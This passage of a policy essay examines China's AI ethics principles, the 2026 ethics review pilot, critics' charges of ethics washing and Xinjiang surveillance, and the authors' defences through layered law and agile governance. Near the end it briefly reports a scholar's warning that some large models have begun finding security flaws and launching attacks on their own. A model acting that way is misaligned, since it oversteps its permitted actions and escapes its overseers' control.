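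The drafters may have copied the phrases from the Norms or another official document. The science ministry set up the Expert Committee and was also among the bodies behind the draft, so its staff may well have had access to the Norms. The shared phrases are still better evidence than SenseTime's use of stock official language. They fit Xue's 2021 claim that the texts gave government departments a usable criterion, although the departments have not credited his committee.

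### The pilot and the authors' views

A month after publishing the Measures, the industry ministry began trying them out. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported on 9 May that the trial would start in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for applying AI in industry. These zones are separate from the science ministry's zones that Zeng described in 2020. The regions are to write more detailed rules, help organisations set up committees, explore building service centres and carry out reviews. They should then turn what they learn into technical standards. The ministry also wants a national network to monitor ethical risks, training materials and regular courses.

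The list of tasks, which includes guiding organisations in establishing committees, suggests that much of the system did not yet exist in May 2026. The service centres and courses resemble the public platforms for evaluation and training that Zeng proposed in 2020, but others could have had the same idea.

China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026) quotes Professor Zeng Tieyong, a specialist in mathematical AI at Beijing Normal-Hong Kong Baptist University, who welcomed the pilot as a move beyond broad principles to a more operational stage. He is not Zeng Yi. His favourable remarks are an outside opinion and don't show what the drafters of the principles think.

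Zeng Yi's view of the Measures is harder to establish. RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, a profile by a British research programme, lists him as a board member of the AI sub-committee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. Under the 2023 rules, the science ministry should seek the national committee's advice on important questions of ethics review. Zeng was therefore well placed to influence the Measures, but his seat does not show that he did or that he approves of them. His language did become firmer after 2020. In the May 2023 *Wenhui Bao* interview, he said that governing AI was no longer an optional exam question but a compulsory one.

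## The charge of symbolism and the authors' answers

Critics who call the Chinese texts symbolic make three complaints: that the texts have no means of enforcement, that companies use ethical language to improve their reputations, and that the state that sponsors the texts uses AI to watch its citizens and single out ethnic minorities. Xue and Zeng have said a good deal about enforcement but less about company motives.

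MERICS set out all three complaints in its 2021 report. It found a large gap between broad principles and the standards, laws and company rules that would put them into practice. Other countries have this gap too, but MERICS thought it especially wide in China, where the Communist Party puts state control ahead of individual rights and sees AI as a way to achieve it. MERICS advised European governments to treat Beijing's statements on AI ethics "with great caution". But it also credited Chinese scholars with a sincere wish to make AI benefit people, and concluded that genuine concern for ethics coexists with mass surveillance and ethnic profiling.

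### Reputation and ethics washing

Baidu, Tencent and Megvii had all published ethics codes by 2021, and MERICS found that the codes resembled one another. Few companies had turned theirs into procedures. MERICS could not tell whether the codes had changed how firms developed products or only made the firms look better. It gave two reasons for doubt. Proper checks take time and money, and the government is often a major customer, so a company can promise ethical restraint and still sell face recognition to the police.

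Chinese scholars call the same problem ethics washing. In *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*, Yang and Du (2025) of Tongji University in Shanghai take the idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who modelled it on greenwashing. They say it has two elements, a hypocritical motive and a false result. Companies benefit from it because they know far more about their products than customers or regulators do, and outsiders would have to spend heavily to check their claims. Yang and Du add that many technology firms have set up ethics committees but little is known about how these work, so people fear that some exist only for show.

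The examples Yang and Du name are all Western, among them the European Union's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI. An early draft of the guidelines contained "red lines", including a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but the final version dropped them. Yang and Du point out that only four of the 52 experts involved were ethicists, and that most of the others came from research institutions and industry. They do not discuss the Expert Committee, but a similar question could be asked about it, since two of its seven original members were company executives.

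The two-part definition matters because a text can achieve nothing without anyone having meant to deceive. MERICS thought the companies' principles and research represented good-faith intentions but mostly lacked measures to carry them out. If that is right, the codes were weak but not ethics washing in Yang and Du's sense. Proving ethics washing would require evidence of motive, such as an internal memo recommending a code to avoid regulation. Neither work presents such evidence about a Chinese company.

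### Surveillance and ethnic profiling

MERICS reported that the authorities in Xinjiang were holding at least one million Muslims in detention camps and using AI to supplement ordinary police methods in repressing Uyghurs and other minorities. People still decided whom to label a terrorist. Elsewhere in China, several video-surveillance projects required systems that could detect Uyghurs. MERICS also reported that companies including Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk had been linked to software for tracking minorities.

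Megvii, which is on that list, has a link to the drafters through its chief executive, Yin Qi, who sat on the Expert Committee. *FRT Regulation in China* (2025), a scholarly chapter on facial recognition, also counts Megvii among the leading firms that supply essential equipment for the technology's widespread use in China.

GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019) had already found that the use of facial recognition against Uyghurs did not match the new Chinese statements on AI ethics. The criticism continued in Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026), which describes how facial recognition, location data and online tracking worked together in Xinjiang and in the national system of COVID-19 controls. It adds that China has exported such tools to other authoritarian states.

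MERICS argues that China's leaders see no contradiction, because they rank national security and stability above privacy and individual rights. The wording of the Governance Principles allows this view. In New America's translation, the first principle bases AI development on "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights" but does not rank the two. MERICS reads "societal security" as stability on the party's terms. An official who accepted that reading could cite the principles to defend a surveillance programme, so adding fines to the text would not stop him.

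Yet the same principle prohibits abuse of AI, and the second calls for an end to bias and discrimination in collecting data and designing algorithms. Software built to pick out Uyghurs seems unlikely to meet that requirement. Critics can therefore cite the text when they object to such software, but it doesn't provide anyone a Uyghur could complain to.

Chinese commentators have made a similar complaint about the United States. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, published its own AI principles. CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives* reports that Chinese commentators called them "false ethics" because the principles did not renounce lethal weapons that use AI.

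### Principles as one layer among several

The authors' first answer is that the principles were meant to work alongside other rules. Zeng (2022) described several kinds of rule that complement each other in *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, an article for *China Daily* written a week after the Chinese government issued a position paper on the subject. He listed the Governance Principles and the Ethical Norms as national guidelines, together with a 2022 party and government opinion on the ethics of science and technology. He also listed laws on personal information and data security, the internet regulator's rules on algorithms, and the Supreme People's Court's provisions on civil cases about facial recognition. On this view, the laws and the courts determine what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

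Xue and Zeng spoke by video link to a panel on AI risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened at the US Capitol on the evening of 29 April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). When Sanders asked what China was doing to regulate AI, Xue said that it had begun with a set of governance principles for general guidance, then added foundational laws, and later regulations on particular technologies and voluntary commitments by companies. He mentioned that he and Zeng had worked together on the committee behind the principles, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He also conceded that the system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there", but did not say what they were.

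One of the laws he named, the Cybersecurity Law, doesn't fit his order of events, because it took effect in 2017, two years before the principles. He may have been thinking of its recent revision, which brought AI into the law.

Privacy is a better test because the law came after the principle. The Governance Principles called for respect for privacy in June 2019, and China passed the Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021. But the legislature had already put a law on personal information into its five-year plan in September 2018, before the Expert Committee existed. The State Council's 2017 AI plan had also called for both laws and ethical norms.

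MERICS, writing shortly before the law passed, gave much of the credit to angry consumers. It described several episodes:

- In 2018 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, suggested that people in China worried less about privacy and would give some of it up for convenience. Social media users objected fiercely.
- In August 2019 users protested almost as soon as the face-swapping app ZAO came out. Regulators quickly ordered its parent company to correct the problems.
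- In 2019 a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its face-recognition entry system, and won.

In a survey the same year, more than 70% of respondents were worried about privacy as facial recognition spread. MERICS concluded that this backlash had played a key role in holding companies to account and pushing regulators towards stricter rules. Zeng's slides from November 2020 summarise similar concerns in a survey of 1,137 people, who did not feel they could forget about privacy even during the pandemic.

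The Governance Principles may still have helped officials argue for the law or word it. But MERICS doesn't trace any part of the law to the principles, and consumer anger and earlier plans are enough to explain why China passed one.

The authors may have had more influence as advisers than through their texts. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) studied the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, but not the privacy law, so his findings can't settle the privacy case. He traced many provisions in the AI rules to the work of academics and think tanks. He named Xue and his Tsinghua colleague Liang Zheng among the notable scholars, and said their institute had produced sophisticated reports with recommendations for China.

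However, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took the lead in writing these rules. The science ministry, which set up the Expert Committee, did not co-sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or synthetic media. Sheehan traces the recommendation rules to the party's alarm in 2017 at news apps that let algorithms choose what people read. Officials later added protections for workers scheduled by algorithms, after journalists and academics had documented the plight of food-delivery riders. Zeng also used the riders as an example in his slides, but Sheehan credits the wider outcry for the protections.

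The science ministry had more say over research ethics. Sheehan notes that it drafted what became the 2022 opinion included in Zeng's list. The 2026 Review Measures cite that opinion, so ethics review shows a path from the authors' circle to binding rules better than privacy does.

The layered answer largely addresses the complaint about enforcement, since China does have laws that bind AI companies. It is a much weaker response to the complaint about surveillance. MERICS found that the data rules restrict companies but leave the government almost free to use personal data for policing. The draft privacy law covered state bodies too, but they could always invoke national security or the public interest. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, likewise found that Chinese privacy laws did not limit the government's access to private data.

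### Agile governance and light sanctions

Xue also defends light sanctions as a deliberate choice. He told Sanders that agile governance has three parts. First, because rules always lag behind technology, a government should act quickly, accept that its first rules will have gaps, and update them. Second, government and companies should stop playing cat and mouse and work together to find and deal with risks. Third, the authorities should avoid heavy punishment when a milder measure may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public.

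Sources differ on the wording of the third part. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Xue's own Institute for AI International Governance, records him advising against heavy punishment "when nudge may work". The Pekingnology transcript instead has "when it may not work", which would rule out only useless punishments. The institute's wording fits the rest of his argument better.

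The theory could explain why a committee would publish principles without penalties, but it doesn't prove that the drafters reasoned this way in 2019. *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, does not mention sanctions in its principle of agile governance.

China's rules on generative AI show how a regulator can act early and correct unworkable rules later, as Xue recommends. According to Sheehan, the internet regulator finished its rules on synthetic media five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Officials decided these rules were not enough and released a new draft by April 2023. It required both training data and generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer of large language models could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated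 the draft, and the final version was much less restrictive. The change also benefited the companies, so a critic could reasonably ask how much of it was correction and how much was lobbying.

The Expert Committee has been slower to update its own texts. It expanded the Governance Principles in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and does not appear to have revised either text since. Most of the quick updates have been to the regulator's binding rules. In Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, Xue himself says that current rules have gaps or lag behind on generative AI and robots.

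Cooperation with companies also has a drawback. When the internet regulator's officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood little of the technical detail, and the companies used metaphors and simplified language. Officials in that position need the companies' help, but they also depend on the companies for much of what they know. Yang and Du say this information gap makes ethics washing possible. A nudge works better if a company believes that someone could discover a breach and impose a harsher sanction, so Xue's case for light sanctions depends on the binding laws in the other layers. His complaint in 2020 that companies were taking too much user data suggests that the principles had not been enough in their first year.

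### Turning values into requirements

Xue's third answer is that values need institutions. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, a speech published on 30 July, Xue (2026) compares AI to the early motor car. Cars did not transform society until there were roads, petrol stations, driving licences, traffic lights and insurance. AI needs equivalents, including audits, certification, rules on who is liable when a system fails, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. He says these would turn fairness and transparency from "slogans" into measurable, enforceable technical requirements.

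Xue was speaking about AI governance in general and did not mention the Governance Principles or the Ethical Norms, so his remark should not be read as a verdict on his committee's work. But it does mean that he and his critics agree on what a principle needs before it can change a product. Zeng was similarly impatient at the Sanders panel, where he said agreement on the dangers of AI was no longer enough and called for concrete, technically feasible action.

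Medical AI shows that such institutions can enforce only the values written into their criteria. MERICS found that by 2021 Chinese regulators had issued a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria, which mostly treated AI as medical equipment. Assessors could therefore test a product for safety and data security, but this approach left out bias, for example when a system works less well for a group that is poorly represented in its training data. Hospital ethics committees did not fill the gap because they had no authority over the technology companies that built most of the systems. The 2026 Review Measures partly correct this by including fairness in the criteria and applying to companies.

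Xue's main concern in the speech was how society can use AI more effectively. He described a reliable system of institutions as a source of competitive advantage, much as he had earlier called innovation and governance two wheels of one vehicle. An audit designed to help people trust and adopt AI may still protect them, but it is less likely to conclude that nobody should build a certain product.

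### Liang Zheng's defence

Liang Zheng, deputy head of Xue's institute, defended the Governance Principles in an interview with the overseas edition of *People's Daily* on 24 July 2026. He said they make the common well-being of humanity the goal of AI development, and that as long as China keeps to that goal, development will not go off course. He contrasted this approach with that of some Western companies, which in his view make their systems more capable and repair the damage afterwards.

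New America's list of the seven original committee members does not include Liang. He may have had some part in the drafting, since outsiders also contributed, but the published lists and launch reports do not identify him as a drafter. His comments are best taken as a close colleague's view.

They are also hard to test. The claim that development will stay on course if people follow the principle is nearly true by definition, and Liang gave no example of a company that had changed course because of it. Some of his other remarks cast doubt on its effect. He said that some Chinese carmakers had blurred the limits of their driver-assistance systems in advertising and then, after an accident, blamed the customer for not reading the manual. He also warned that some large models had shown early signs this year of finding security flaws and carrying out attacks on their own, and that effective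 ways to deal with such behaviour were lacking.

He was more persuasive on method, describing agile governance as small, quick steps. When a problem appears, he said, officials should first ask whether existing rules can handle it, and courts can issue an interpretation without waiting for a new law. He said the internet regulator has issued dozens of rules in this way, and brought in its measures on facial recognition only after full discussion. But rules made this way often follow the problem, which weakens his contrast with Western companies that fix problems afterwards.

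### No direct reply on surveillance

On 31 May 2019, within a week of the Beijing AI Principles, MIT Technology Review noted that critics widely condemned the Chinese government for using AI to monitor citizens. It said the talk of privacy and freedom would be easy to dismiss as disingenuous, but saw a surprising willingness to discuss these subjects in Chinese policy circles. The following month Zeng discussed the Governance Principles on *The Point*, a CGTN programme, but the Institute of Automation's notice of the broadcast does not record what he said.

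A search of the authors' public statements found no direct reply to the charge about state policing or Xinjiang. This does not show what any of them thinks. Sheehan notes that people who work on policy in China must treat certain topics as taboo.

The closest remark is in Zeng's 2020 slides, under the heading of the long-term effects of abusing AI. He criticised facial and emotion recognition in classrooms. He said it had emerged in China, America and the EU, and that it changed relations between teachers and pupils in a "bad and unreliable way". He imagined a child who grew up under constant analysis and took revenge by inventing a technology to save people from "AI Surveillance". On the next slide he raised the counterargument that such systems might help to prevent bullying. He did not mention the police.
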